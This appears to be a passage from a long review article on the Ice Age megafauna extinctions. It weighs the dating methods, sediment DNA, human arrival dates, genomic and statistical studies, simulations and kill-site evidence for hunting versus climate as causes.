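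To test the method, they simulated fossils of a species that died out exactly 15,000 years ago, with 50 finds per run and five different patterns of decline. GRIWM came closest to the true date when finds became steadily rarer towards the end. An older method, which assumes finds are spread evenly over time, gave an interval that included the true date about 90% of the time when the spread was even, but almost never when finds dwindled. GRIWM can give too wide an interval for a species that vanished abruptly.

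Saltré (2015) compared several methods on simulated data and Australian fossils, and found that only GRIWM both had high accuracy and never misclassified living species as extinct or extinct species as living. Bradshaw was a co-author, so the test was not fully independent. *Estimating extinction time using radiocarbon dates* (2024) introduced a successor to GRIWM, called CRIWM, for calibrated dates, whose errors often do not follow a bell curve.

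### DNA and fungus spores in sediment

An animal leaves only one skeleton, but it sheds DNA throughout its life in dung, urine and hair, and frozen ground can preserve that DNA for tens of thousands of years. Haile, Froese and colleagues (2009), in *Ancient DNA reveals late survival of mammoth and horse in interior Alaska*, found DNA from both animals in permafrost and concluded that they had survived there until at least 10,500 years ago. Researchers had previously used dated bones and teeth to place their disappearance between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago.

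In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported even later survivors in *Late Quaternary dynamics of Arctic biota from ancient environmental genomics*. They found mammoth DNA in North American sediment about 8,600 years old and in sediment from Siberia's Taimyr Peninsula about 3,900 years old.

These dates are for the sediment, and the DNA could be older. Miller and Simpson (2022), in *When did mammoths go extinct?*, pointed out that the DNA had been dated to about 4,600 to 7,000 years after the most recent mammoth fossils on the two continents. They argued that carcasses decay so slowly in the Arctic that they could have released DNA into the soil for thousands of years after death. "The issue is you have no idea how old that DNA is," Miller said in the University of Cincinnati's *UC finds mammoth problem with extinction timeline* (2022). Wang's team agreed in *Reply to: When did mammoths go extinct?*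 (2022) that it was reasonable to ask whether older remains had contributed DNA to younger deposits.

Later work has strengthened the objection. On the Yamal Peninsula in western Siberia, researchers found mammoth and woolly rhinoceros DNA throughout lake mud that was only a few hundred years old, probably because thawing permafrost had released it. DNA alone now seems too weak to establish late survival on the mainland, and a directly dated bone would be much better evidence. Late survival is still possible, since bones show that mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago.

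Fungus spores in lake mud record how abundant large herbivores were. Fungi such as *Sporormiella* grow on dung, and wind and water carry their spores into lakes. If spores become rarer in later layers, there was probably less dung nearby. *Mammal extinction facilitated biome shift and human population change* combined spore counts with dated bones in East-Central Europe. Large herbivores declined there after about 17,700 years ago, as warmth-loving trees and grassland spread. The region's people disappeared about 15,200 years ago, and one estimate puts the local end of the woolly mammoth at about 13,800. Bones alone would have dated the mammoths' disappearance but missed the decline nearly 4,000 years earlier.

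Researchers cannot tell from spores alone which species declined, because the fungi grow on the dung of many animals. Changes in the size or wetness of a lake can also alter how many spores reach the sampled mud. A fall in spores is best treated as evidence that herbivore numbers fell. Dating the extinctions still requires bones or DNA.

### When people arrived

For decades, the usual estimate for when people reached the Americas was about 14,000 years ago, based on stone tools, according to Fordham (2023), in *White Sands fossil footprints challenge notions about human history*. *New age constraints for human entry into the Americas* reports that the earliest securely dated sites are about 14,500 to 16,000 years old. Human footprints on an old lake bed at White Sands, New Mexico, may be thousands of years older.

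The original researchers dated the footprints to between about 23,000 and 21,000 years ago, using seeds of the water plant *Ruppia* from the same layers. DRI's *Footprints Claimed as Evidence of Ice Age Humans in North America* presents critics' objection that water plants can absorb old carbon dissolved in groundwater, which would make the seeds look older than they are. The critics proposed dating land plants, which take their carbon from the air, and dating quartz by luminescence.

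In 2023 the original team reported that conifer pollen gave ages similar to those of the seeds, and that quartz from the footprint layers gave a minimum age of about 21,500 years, according to USGS's *Study confirms age of oldest fossil human footprints in North America*. The dates were still disputed in October 2025, when *Characterizing the American Upper Paleolithic* noted the suggestion that the radiocarbon dates might be 3,000 to 7,000 years too old. It added that footprints only about 16,000 years old would still be among the oldest evidence of people in the Americas.

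Springer, Pigati and colleagues (2026), in *Humans experienced abrupt environmental changes at White Sands*, have since measured the error. By handling pollen better, they cut its dating uncertainty fivefold, then compared pollen and seed dates from the same levels. The seed dates from the lower part of the site were too old by up to about 1,330 radiocarbon years. After correcting for this, the team dated the footprints to between 23,500 and 21,700 years ago. They also matched chemical traces of past rainfall in the mud with a warming event in Greenland's ice cores, and found no other event close in time that would fit a larger correction.

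The critics were right about the old carbon, but the error it caused seems far too small for the footprints to be only 16,000 years old. The match with Greenland is weaker support than the pollen, because the correlation was only 0.40 and the team used it to choose among four versions of the chronology. Many of the researchers also worked on the original study. The excavated layers contain tracks of mammoths or their relatives and of ground sloths, so if the dates are right, people and these animals shared the site for nearly two thousand years.

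In Australia the dispute is about Madjedbebe, a rock shelter in the far north. Excavators led by Chris Clarkson used luminescence to date its lowest dense layer of stone tools to about 65,000 years ago. Sceptics suspect that the tools sank through loose sand into older layers. They also point out that Aboriginal Australians carry Neanderthal DNA from interbreeding that probably happened around 50,000 to 45,000 years ago, so their ancestors could hardly have reached Australia much earlier. But an earlier population might have left few or no descendants, and some geneticists working with maternally inherited DNA favour an arrival about 60,000 years ago.

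The gap between people's arrival and the peak of extinctions depends heavily on which arrival date is used. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, a statistical analysis, put the first arrival at about 55,600 years ago and the peak of extinctions at about 42,100, a gap of 13,500 years. Madjedbebe's date lengthens the gap to about 23,000 years, while an arrival 50,000 years ago shortens it to about 8,000. The analysis also dated the loss of five genera to between 61,000 and 51,000 years ago. All five would have met people if Madjedbebe's date is right, and perhaps none if people came 50,000 years ago.

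Madagascar has the widest disagreement about when people arrived, relative to the age of its extinctions. In 2018 James Hansford and colleagues described elephant bird bones, about 10,500 years old, with marks they interpreted as butchery. Other researchers doubt that people made the marks, and the island has no securely dated settlement anywhere near that old. *Late Holocene spread of pastoralism coincides with endemic megafaunal extinction on Madagascar* found that the earliest dated sheep and zebu cattle in the southwest are about 1,000 years old, as are the last dated hippopotamus and giant tortoise there. If the cut marks are genuine, people had reached the island more than 9,000 years before those animals disappeared. But a few visitors with stone tools might have lived very differently from a settled population that kept herds. The relevant date for an extinction may be when people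 became numerous or changed how they lived, which can be long after they first arrived.

### Alaska's horses

Horses died out in Ice Age Alaska but survived in Eurasia. According to Scientific American's *Climate Change Blamed for Pleistocene Megafauna Bust and Boom*, the biologist R. Dale Guthrie concluded from radiocarbon dates that Alaska's horses had been declining long before people arrived and vanished 1,000 years before the mammoths. This sequence counted against the idea that hunters killed off the mammoths first and the resulting change in vegetation wiped out the other animals.

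Guthrie's youngest horse bones were about 12,500 radiocarbon years old, and people apparently arrived about 12,000 radiocarbon years ago, so the horses seemed to have died out first. Solow, Roberts and Robbirt (2006), in *On the pleistocene extinctions of Alaskan mammoths and horses*, then allowed for missing fossils and dating errors. According to WHOI's summary of their result, *Humans, Mammoths and Horses* (2006), the possibility that horses survived the arrival of people could not be ruled out. Bradshaw and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they applied GRIWM to the same dates. Their central estimate for the horses' extinction was 12,200 radiocarbon years ago, slightly before people arrived, but the uncertainty range allowed for either order. They also found that the horses probably disappeared at least 300 radiocarbon years before the mammoths.

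Once converted to approximate calendar years, these dates can be compared with Haile and colleagues' sediment DNA and with the older footprints at White Sands. People coming from Asia probably passed through or near Alaska on their way south, but the footprints do not prove that anyone lived in interior Alaska 23,500 years ago.

| Evidence for the last Alaskan horses | People arrive 13,900 years ago | People arrive 23,500 years ago |
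|---|---|---|
| Youngest bones, about 14,700 years ago | Horses gone 800 years before people | 8,800 years of overlap |
| GRIWM estimate, about 14,100 years ago | Horses gone 200 years before people | 9,400 years of overlap |
| Sediment DNA, about 10,500 years ago | 3,400 years of overlap | 13,000 years of overlap |

Changing either date is enough to reverse the order. If the horses disappeared before people arrived, overkill cannot explain their loss from Alaska. If they survived for a few centuries after people arrived, which the GRIWM interval allows, the timing fits overkill well, although it would also fit a change in climate at the same time.

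An overlap of 3,400 years contradicts the version of overkill in which newcomers wiped out the animals within centuries, but it is consistent with a slower process. Wong describes a computer simulation by John Alroy in which even light hunting eventually drove most large North American mammals to extinction, too gradually for the hunters to notice. The estimate of the overlap depends, however, on the DNA being as old as the sediment around it, which is less certain since the findings at Yamal.

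An overlap of 9,000 years or more would be much harder to reconcile with overkill. A defender of overkill could argue that the first people were too few to matter, or died out, and that a later, larger population hunted the animals to extinction. This is plausible because sites older than 16,000 years are scarce, but it would need independent evidence, such as a sharp rise in the number of archaeological sites shortly before the horses disappeared. Without such evidence, the same argument could explain an overlap of any length, so the dates could no longer test overkill.

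## Telling human arrival apart from climate change

People spread through the Americas as the last ice age was ending, so extinctions from hunting and from climate change would have happened at about the same time. Even perfect dates would therefore not settle what caused them. The climate warmed abruptly about 14,700 years ago, entered a cold period called the Younger Dryas about 12,900 years ago, and warmed again about 11,700 years ago. Hunters using Clovis points, a type of stone spearhead, spread across North America shortly before the Younger Dryas. At least 37 genera of large mammals disappeared from the continent. The last appearance dates of 16 of them fall between 13,800 and 11,400 years ago, according to *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021).

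When two possible causes occur together, their effects are hard to separate, a problem statisticians call confounding. Here, climate change also influenced human arrival, because melting ice opened up land that people could settle. A continent where people arrived once and the ice age ended once offers little to compare, so researchers look for times and places where only one of the two causes was present.

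### Breaking the tie

People reached different regions at very different times. Svenning and colleagues date the main losses of large animals in Australia and New Guinea to between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and say losses in the Americas began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Islands generally lost their large animals later: Sardinia about 7,500 years ago, the Antilles about 4,000, Madagascar about 1,000 and New Zealand about 600.

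No single climatic event can explain losses spread over so long a period, but different events in different places could. The ice-age climate changed so often that a researcher can nearly always find a change close in time to an extinction and may wrongly blame it. It is just as easy to blame humans wrongly, because people stayed once they had arrived, so every later extinction happened "after human arrival", even if it came thousands of years later. The late island losses are the hardest to explain by climate, because those animals had survived the end of the ice age and died out while the climate was fairly stable.

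For about a million years, the world has gone through cycles of cold and warmth lasting roughly 100,000 years each. Several earlier cycles had larger northern ice sheets or more severe cooling than the last one. They killed off many trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic, but no earlier cycle caused losses of large animals comparable to those in the last one. Elephants or their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, until about 10,000 years ago.

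Those who favour a climatic cause reply that the last cycle was unusual. Stewart and colleagues point out that during the Younger Dryas the contrast between summer and winter was close to its peak, carbon dioxide was rising quickly, and vegetation in some regions changed within a century. Shorter growing seasons and less nutritious plants would have favoured deer over mammoths. But Svenning and colleagues cite evidence of similarly abrupt climate swings throughout the last 1.5 million years. They also note that spores of dung fungi became scarce in eastern North America before the Younger Dryas began. The Younger Dryas cannot explain the Australian losses, which happened some 30,000 years earlier.

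The bias towards large bodies is also evidence that humans were the cause, though weak by itself, because large animals are vulnerable to both hunting and climate change. They provide more meat and breed slowly, so even light hunting can kill them faster than they reproduce. But slow breeding, small populations and a need for large territories also put them at risk when a changing climate breaks up their habitat. The size bias is much stronger evidence when combined with the earlier record, because the climate-driven extinctions of the past 66 million years were not biased towards large animals in this way.

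### Severity and the novelty of humans

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, used a statistical test to compare regions. They mapped 177 mammal species of at least 10 kg that disappeared from the world, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They divided the mainland into 229 regions, mostly countries or states, and calculated what share of its large mammal species each had lost.

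To represent climate, they used the changes in temperature and rainfall between the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and today. To represent people, they sorted the regions into three groups by how new humans were to the local animals:

- sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved
- most of Eurasia, where earlier hominins such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals lived before *Homo sapiens* arrived
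- the Americas, Australia and Japan, where *Homo sapiens* came first

These three groups alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between regions, compared with 20% for the best model based only on climate. No region in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammal species. Where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, all but three regions lost at least 30%, and Uruguay lost 78%. Southern South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar changes in climate but very different losses. California lost 21 species, or 53%, even though its climate was relatively stable.

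The test compares places rather than sequences of events, so dating errors of a few thousand years make little difference to it, but it also cannot show that people arrived before the animals died. Critics also distrust the fossil data behind global studies. About a third of Australia's extinct megafauna species have no dates, according to the 2025 review by Stewart and colleagues. Sandom's team reduced this problem by counting only species with a directly dated site from the period, and the results held when they added doubtful species or raised the size limit to 44 kg. Most Australian losses came before the coldest part of the ice age, so the team also tested the climate change leading up to it, which explained the extinctions even less well.

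A more serious weakness is that the 229 regions are far from independent. Texas shared many of its lost species with its neighbours, and the human variable only sorts the continents into three groups. Human history remained a significant predictor after Sandom's team corrected for similarity between neighbouring regions, but that correction can't make up for the small number of continents. Anything else that set Africa apart from Eurasia, and Eurasia from the Americas and Australia, could produce the same pattern. The best reply is that climate change, the main rival explanation, does not divide the continents this way, and that the islands, which the study left out, provide many more human arrivals to check.

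Svenning and colleagues report that a 2023 global analysis led by Rhys Lemoine also found only a weak link between the severity of extinctions and the size of climate changes. This is not fully independent confirmation, because Lemoine co-wrote their review and Jens-Christian Svenning co-wrote Sandom's study.

The usual explanation for why animals fared worse where humans were newer is that African animals evolved alongside hominins and became wary of them, while American and Australian animals were naive prey. Africa and southern Asia may also have already lost their most vulnerable species. Africa's large plant-eaters were declining long before the Late Quaternary, and ABC Color's *Desaparición de megaherbívoros africanos* (2026) reports a study that dates the start of their losses to 7.2 million years ago, well before human hunting. Africa's low recent losses may therefore partly reflect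 an older decline that humans did not start. Disease may also have kept human numbers down there.

Whichever explanation is right, previous contact with hominins seems to matter more than when *Homo sapiens* arrived. Sandom's team tested the arrival date as a predictor, and it performed worse than the three groups.

### Population histories in living genomes

The DNA of species that survived also provides evidence. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used it to estimate the past population sizes of 139 species of large mammals.

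An animal has two copies of its genome, one from each parent. At any point in the genome, the two copies descend from a single ancestral copy, and the number of differences between them shows roughly how long ago that ancestral copy existed. In an idealised population of N breeding animals, the chance that two copies came from the same copy one generation earlier is 1/(2N), which is 1 in 2,000 for 1,000 animals and 1 in 20,000 for 10,000. If the shared ancestral copies for an unusually large part of the genome date from one period, the population was probably small then.

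Populations shrank in 91% of the species. The overall population trend fell by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89% since then. To see whether climate could explain the fall, Bergman's team fitted each species' history to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used the result to predict the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good for the first 25,000 of those years but then grew steadily worse, and populations ended up far smaller than predicted. The team also compared 32 models fitted to the whole period. The most accurate model used no climate data and included only a gradual decline beginning when people arrived.

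The failed climate prediction is more convincing than the fit with human arrival, because the human-arrival variable is just a decline that starts when humans arrive. It would fit a fall from any cause that began at about that time.

Another problem is that if a species splits into isolated groups, its genome can show the same signal as a change in population size. Bergman and colleagues answer that 139 such different species are unlikely to have split up in similar ways at about the same time, which seems right. Their answer on timing is weaker. Their comparisons use windows of 25,000 years, while the Younger Dryas lasted about 1,200, so they cannot test its effects. The American declines also began before people are known to have arrived. The estimated turning points on all the continents fall between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and even the White Sands footprints are only about 23,000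 years old. The team suggests that cooling may have started the American decline and people later kept numbers low, or that people arrived earlier than anyone has shown.

The genomes therefore add a different kind of evidence for the argument that large mammals went through several earlier ice ages without a comparable fall in numbers. The genomes are much less useful for deciding what happened in America.

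### Counting dated bones in North America

The best-known statistical case for climate as the cause comes from Stewart and colleagues' 2021 study. It used radiocarbon dates to estimate population sizes, assuming that larger populations leave more remains, such as mammoth bones or human hearths. The team compared 521 dated megafauna remains with 938 dates from archaeological sites and with a temperature record from Greenland ice.

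Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had already analysed the same dates. They linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate, with the cause varying by species and region. They added up the ranges of possible years for all the dates and treated the height of the resulting curve as population size. Stewart's team objected that this confuses uncertainty about a bone's age with a real change in the number of animals, so they instead drew many possible sequences of dates, ran a regression on each, and combined the results.

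One study found no relationship between the number of people and the number of animals. It found that animal numbers fell when the temperature fell, both between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago and over the longer period from 20,000 to 10,000 years ago. The result was the same for all species together and for individual species and regions.

Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, replied that the data could not support this conclusion. Some of the dates treated as archaeological might have nothing to do with people. Bones also decay, so fewer survive from earlier periods. Because those periods were closer to the coldest part of the ice age, bone counts and temperature could be correlated even if climate had no effect on the animals.

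In their *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist* (2022), Stewart's team removed the disputed dates and restricted the analysis to between 14,200 and 11,700 years ago. Temperatures fell for more than half of that period, so decay alone should no longer produce the same correlation. The result did not change. The team conceded that future work should explicitly account for each count's dependence on the one before it. They answered the specific criticisms well, but a few hundred bones are still weak evidence for a continent's population history.

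Even accurate counts of people might be a poor measure of hunting pressure. Suppose a herd would grow by 3% a year without hunting, and a fixed number of hunters kills 5% of it each year. The herd shrinks by about 2% a year and loses 87% of its animals within a century. Because the number of hunters stays the same, a regression would show no link between human and animal numbers, even though hunting caused the whole decline.

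A link between temperature and animal numbers does not show that climate caused the final extinctions. Populations of surviving species also grew and shrank with the climate, and the lost species had lived through colder periods than the Younger Dryas. Stewart's team accepts that people could have killed off populations already in decline, or that a few hunters could have removed the largest plant-eaters and so changed the habitat for everything else. However, they found that horses and sabre-toothed cats were declining while mammoths and mastodons were still increasing, which is the wrong order for such a chain of effects. Their study is good evidence against the idea that a fast-growing human population reduced animal numbers in step with its own growth, but much weaker evidence that the animals would have died out without people.

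### Simulating a world without hunters

A simulation can separate the two causes by removing one of them. Timmermann, Venugopal and Raia (2025), in *Quantifying the effects of climate change and human predation on the extinction*, built a global model of 2,178 mammal species, including humans, that compete, eat one another and spread across the map as the climate changes. A much simpler equation of the same family, with one species of prey, shows the principle:

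dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hHN.

N is the number of animals, r is their maximum growth rate, K is the number the habitat can support, H is the number of hunters, and h is the share of the animals that each hunter kills in a year. If the total share killed each year is below the maximum growth rate (hH < r), the population settles at K(1 − hH/r). If it is above that rate, the population falls to zero, however many animals the habitat can support.

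In the full model, no megafauna extinction occurred when the researchers switched off human hunting. Climate change at the end of the ice age mattered mainly because it made parts of Eurasia more suitable for people, which sped up the overkill. A later paper, *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026), gives climate a larger role. In that paper, harsh conditions in the coldest part of the ice age favoured decline, and the spread of modern humans then played a "crucial role" in driving mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths to extinction.

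A 2025 description of the model by Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues reports a good match to the observed distribution of mammal species and biomass. This is a useful check, but it does not show that the assumed hunting rates are right. The results also depend on the form of the equations. In the simple version above, a worse climate lowers K and reduces the number of animals, but it cannot eliminate them unless K falls to zero. The full model is far more detailed, but if it shares this feature, its runs would tend to show climate alone causing declines and hunting causing extinctions. These results come from conference abstracts, which do not give the number of real extinctions the model reproduces or show how the outcome changes with the hunting rate. For now, they make the human explanation more plausible but add little to the case from the global pattern.

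### Why a count of papers is not a probability

For a 2025 review, Stewart and colleagues recorded the main cause of extinction proposed in each of 360 papers published from 1959 to 2024. The cause was humans in 82 papers (23%), climate in another 82 (23%), and both in 71 (20%). A third of the papers gave no main cause.

Conclusions varied by field and region. In ecology journals, 36% of papers named humans as the main cause and 17% named climate. In Quaternary science, the study of the last 2.6 million years, 31% named climate and 15% named humans. Most archaeology papers (58%) named no main cause. Global studies overwhelmingly attributed the extinctions to humans, as did almost all studies of islands, while climate was the leading explanation in studies of Eurasia and the Arctic.

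These figures do not mean there is a 23% probability that humans were responsible, because a paper that names no cause may have been about something else, such as the diet of an extinct sloth. Among the 235 papers that did choose humans, climate or both, 65% gave humans at least a joint role. That share is not a probability either, because the papers address different questions. Ten papers attributing the decline of mammoths in Siberia to climate would count ten times as much as one global study of 177 species, although they concern a single species. The papers are also not independent. Teams reuse each other's data, as Stewart's did with Broughton and Weitzel's, and the same researchers write many of the papers. Mathew Stewart led both the review and the 2021 study that favoured climate.

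Global and regional studies reach different conclusions partly because they can detect different things. Regional researchers usually know their fossils and dates better, but they often have only one human arrival to study, and it may coincide with a change in climate. Global researchers work with rougher data but can compare many arrivals. The global comparison deserves more weight on what caused the wave of extinctions as a whole, but less on why a particular species disappeared from a particular place.

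### When both causes were needed

Many researchers attribute the extinctions to both humans and climate. Among papers that cited humans, climate or both as the main explanation, the share citing both rose from 19% in 2010–2014 to 35% in recent years. A review by Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026), in *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, concludes that climate alone is "clearly insufficient" to explain the pattern, but that a combination is reasonably well supported for some species. Pasquale Raia also worked on the simulations by Timmermann and Venugopal, so the review and the simulations are not independent.

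The simple hunting equation shows how climate change and hunting could together wipe out a species that would have survived either one alone. Suppose a habitat supports 10,000 animals, and a population below 500 will probably die out from disease or a run of bad winters. If climate change destroys 80% of the habitat, 2,000 animals remain. If hunters instead kill animals at 80% of the population's maximum growth rate, 2,000 also remain. With both pressures, the population falls to 400 and probably dies out.

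Sandom and colleagues doubt that climate stress often made hunting deadlier. If it had, they argue, then among the regions where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, losses should have been worst where the climate changed most. They found no such link. Temperature change predicted losses only in Eurasia, and even this might be an indirect human effect, because the cold north had sheltered animals from earlier hominins until modern humans arrived. This is a reasonable argument against a strong combined effect everywhere, but the difference between two average climates thousands of years apart is a crude measure of climate stress and could easily miss a short crisis.

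If some extinctions needed both causes, "caused by humans" can mean different things. Suppose 100 species died out. Hunting alone would have killed 60 of them, climate change alone would have killed 10, and the other 30 died only because both were present. Without people, 90 would have survived, and without climate change, 40 would have. In that sense humans caused 90% of the extinctions and climate change caused 40%, which adds up to more than 100% because 30 species count towards both. Sandom's 64% instead measures how well human history accounts for differences between regions, so a cause that acted equally everywhere would score zero.

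The claim that humans caused many extinctions depends on how many species would have survived without people (90 in the example). The global pattern and the record of earlier ice ages make it likely that most of the lost megafauna would have, though nobody can yet give a reliable number. A base rate for extinctions when humans arrive in a stable climate would use the smaller figure of 60, because the 30 species that needed both causes would have survived. The most direct evidence for that rate comes from recent extinctions on islands, many of which people first reached long after the ice age ended.

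## How strong the evidence against humans is on each continent

People and large animals often shared the continents for thousands of years, and the evidence that people caused the extinctions varies greatly between continents. No Australian fossil clearly shows that a person killed one of the extinct giants, but in southern South America, most of the bones at many early campsites come from extinct animals. People have hunted big game in Africa for a very long time, yet most of its large mammals survived, so proof that people hunted a species does not by itself show that they wiped it out.

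### Australia

The statistical analysis that put Australia's peak of extinctions about 13,500 years after people arrived used 659 fossil ages that met strict quality standards. The researchers compared the number of genera lost in each 2,000-year period with six measures of climate. None predicted the losses, even after allowing for delayed effects. All 16 genera in the analysis had survived an apparently drier period between about 100,000 and 80,000 years ago.

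This is weaker evidence against climate than it sounds. The data supported a model with climate as a predictor of the losses at most 1.2 times as strongly as a model without it. A ratio near 1 means the data barely favour either model, so the test found no effect of climate but did not rule one out. Sixteen genera are also very few for a regression, and the researchers accept that climate could have mattered in areas too small to show up in continent-wide data.

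A seabed core from off south-west Australia adds a continuous record of one region. *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction* reports that spores of dung fungi were plentiful there from 150,000 to 45,000 years ago, then fell sharply by 43,100 years ago. Vegetation and fires had changed substantially about 70,000 years ago, when the climate was much drier than today's, but the spores stayed plentiful for another 25,000 years. If people spread across the continent about 47,000 years ago, the decline came within 4,000 years of their spread, but the gap is much longer if they came earlier.

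The best case for climate as the cause of extinction comes from South Walker Creek in Queensland. *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* (Hocknull, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes at least 13 extinct species from the site, including a kangaroo that weighed about 274 kg. The youngest deposit is about 40,100 years old. The paper also compares the last reliably dated animals in three river basins with records of lake levels, river flow and rainfall. The Lake Eyre basin began to dry out about 48,000 years ago, the Murray-Darling basin about 45,000 and the Fitzroy basin, which contains South Walker Creek, about 40,000. In each basin, the youngest megafauna date from the start of the drying or just before it.

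The interior apparently lost its animals before the north and the coasts, the reverse of what we would expect if extinctions had closely followed the spread of people. The oldest known site of human occupation in the region around South Walker Creek is 380 km away and only about 19,000 years old. A continent-wide analysis could also miss a drought that moved from basin to basin. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* makes the related criticism that most studies compare dates and ignore geography.

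But the order of the losses depends on a few dated sites, and a single new one can change it. The statistical analysis dated the extinction of *Palorchestes*, a large plant-eating marsupial, to more than 51,000 years ago. Fossils from South Walker Creek show that it was still alive about 40,100 years ago, when people had already reached much of the mainland. Hocknull and colleagues also acknowledge that a drying basin may preserve fewer bones, which would make animals seem to disappear when the water did, and that archaeologists have found few sites older than 30,000 years in eastern Australia, so people may have lived near South Walker Creek without leaving any known trace.

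Direct evidence of hunting has become weaker with closer study. The best-known example was a notched shin bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia. Michael Archer and others interpreted the notch as butchery in 1980, but Archer later helped overturn that reading. Archer, Akerman and colleagues scanned the bone and found nine long cracks that formed as it dried (*Australia's First Peoples*, 2025). A short crack beneath the notch stops where it meets two of the long ones, so it must have formed after them. The bone was therefore already dry, and probably fossilised, when someone cut it, perhaps to remove it from the cave deposit.

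The other three current claims have problems too. Quolls, small marsupial carnivores, probably made the marks on a *Diprotodon* tooth from Victoria. Researchers still dispute whether eggshell from several sites came from the giant bird *Genyornis* or a much smaller bird. A *Diprotodon* bone from the Warratyi rock shelter, found in a layer more than 46,000 years old, has no tool marks, and people might have carried it there as a fossil.

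The lack of kill sites in Australia and New Guinea does not rule out hunting. Archer told Science News in *An ancient bone recasts how Indigenous Australians treated megafauna* that there was no evidence of mass slaughter, but also said, "That's not to say that it didn't happen." Only fossils from the period when people and megafauna overlapped could show hunting, and more than three quarters of the combined landmass has no reliably dated megafauna site from between 57,000 and 29,000 years ago. Human responsibility seems more likely than not, because the animals had survived earlier dry periods, but the case rests almost entirely on timing.

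### North America's kill sites

Clovis hunters may have overlapped with mammoths for only a few centuries. But if the dates for the White Sands footprints are right, people and megafauna shared North America for roughly 10,000 years. The climate changed abruptly near the end of that time, so the dates alone cannot show what caused the extinctions. Much of the debate has therefore been about what people did with the animals.

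Archaeologists accept a butchery site only if tools of the right age lie with the bones and there is evidence that people used the carcass. *Estimating the frequency of coincidental spatial associations* (Mackie and Haas 2021) counts 14 such sites in North America for mammoths and other extinct relatives of elephants. At least 31 other sites have tools and bones together but do not meet this standard.

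Critics of overkill argue that there are far too few kill sites. Grayson and Meltzer (2002) reviewed the evidence for Clovis hunting and became leading proponents of this objection. They argue that if hunters had wiped out dozens of genera, there should be more kill sites and a wider range of victims. *Overkill, glacial history, and the extinction of North America's Ice Age megafauna* adds that other species died out in the same period and many surviving species changed significantly, which suggests a broader cause, such as the ecological upheaval at the end of the ice age.

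The reply is that we shouldn't expect many kill sites. If museums held 1,000 mammoth skeletons spread evenly over 50,000 years, and people hunted mammoths only in the last 1,000 years, about 20 skeletons would date from the hunting period, and some of those animals would have died naturally. Wolfe and Broughton tested this idea across species and, according to the University of Utah's *Pleistocene Megafaunal Extinctions in North America*, found that the number of archaeological finds of each large animal was proportional to its number of fossils. Extinct animals were therefore not unusually rare at kill sites.

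This weakens the objection considerably, but it also makes kill sites a poor test of overkill. If hunting a species to extinction would leave only a few sites, finding a few doesn't prove that it happened, because occasional hunting might leave just as many.

Mackie and Haas asked how many of the 31 doubtful sites could be coincidences. They scattered simulated archaeological sites and animal remains across a landscape, matching the known densities and sizes, and counted how often the two overlapped by chance. In one version both clustered around water, where people and animals would gather. Chance produced too few overlaps to explain the real record, and they concluded that between 17 and 26 of the doubtful sites are probably genuine. That would bring the total to between 31 and 40. Even a genuine site would not show that people had killed the animals, since people scavenging a carcass also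 leave tools beside the bones.

### Hunters or scavengers

In July 2026 two teams reached very different conclusions about how the first Americans got their meat. Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues analysed animal bones from 50 sites of three early cultures, one in Alaska and Yukon, one across North America and one in South America. Megaherbivores provided between 83% and 88% of the food, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*.

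Potter's team estimated how many animals of each size lived near each site and compared this with the bones that people left. Mammoths and giant sloths dominated the remains although they were rare in the landscape, and rabbits and mice barely appeared. Generalist hunters should have eaten mainly the most common animals. The tools included large spear points and butchery tools, but no fishing gear or equipment for processing plants.

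The headline percentage depends heavily on body size, because the team multiplied the number of animals by the edible meat on each. A camp that ate one mammoth with 2,000 kg of meat and 300 rabbits with 1 kg each would get 87% of its meat from the mammoth. Small bones also decay more easily, so the team artificially raised the counts of small animals. Megaherbivores still supplied most of the food.

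The other team, which included Metin Eren and David Meltzer, concluded that archaeologists currently can't reliably tell a hunted mammoth from a scavenged one, according to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*. There are 15 well-documented sites where Clovis points lie with the remains of mammoths, mastodons or gomphotheres (another extinct relative of elephants), but hunters and scavengers could have left the same combination. Nearly all meat-eating animals scavenge, as do many human groups, so the team thinks Clovis people probably both hunted and scavenged.

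The two results are more compatible than they look, because Potter's comparison with natural abundance can separate specialists from generalists but cannot easily separate hunters from scavengers. A dead mammoth is easy to find and can feed a camp for a long time, whereas other animals will usually eat a dead rabbit before people find it. If 1,000 mammoths live in an area, 5% die naturally each year, and people find a tenth of the carcasses and get 2,000 kg of meat from each, they have 10,000 kg a year, enough for 27 people to eat a kilogram a day. Scavenging could therefore have supplied a small band with a lot of mammoth meat, although much of it would have spoiled.

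Other evidence makes regular hunting plausible but doesn't show how common it was. Texas State University reported that a team led by David Kilby disputed earlier work by Eren's group and concluded that Clovis points were designed and used to hunt large Ice Age mammals. Meltzer also accepts that Clovis people probably hunted mammoths.

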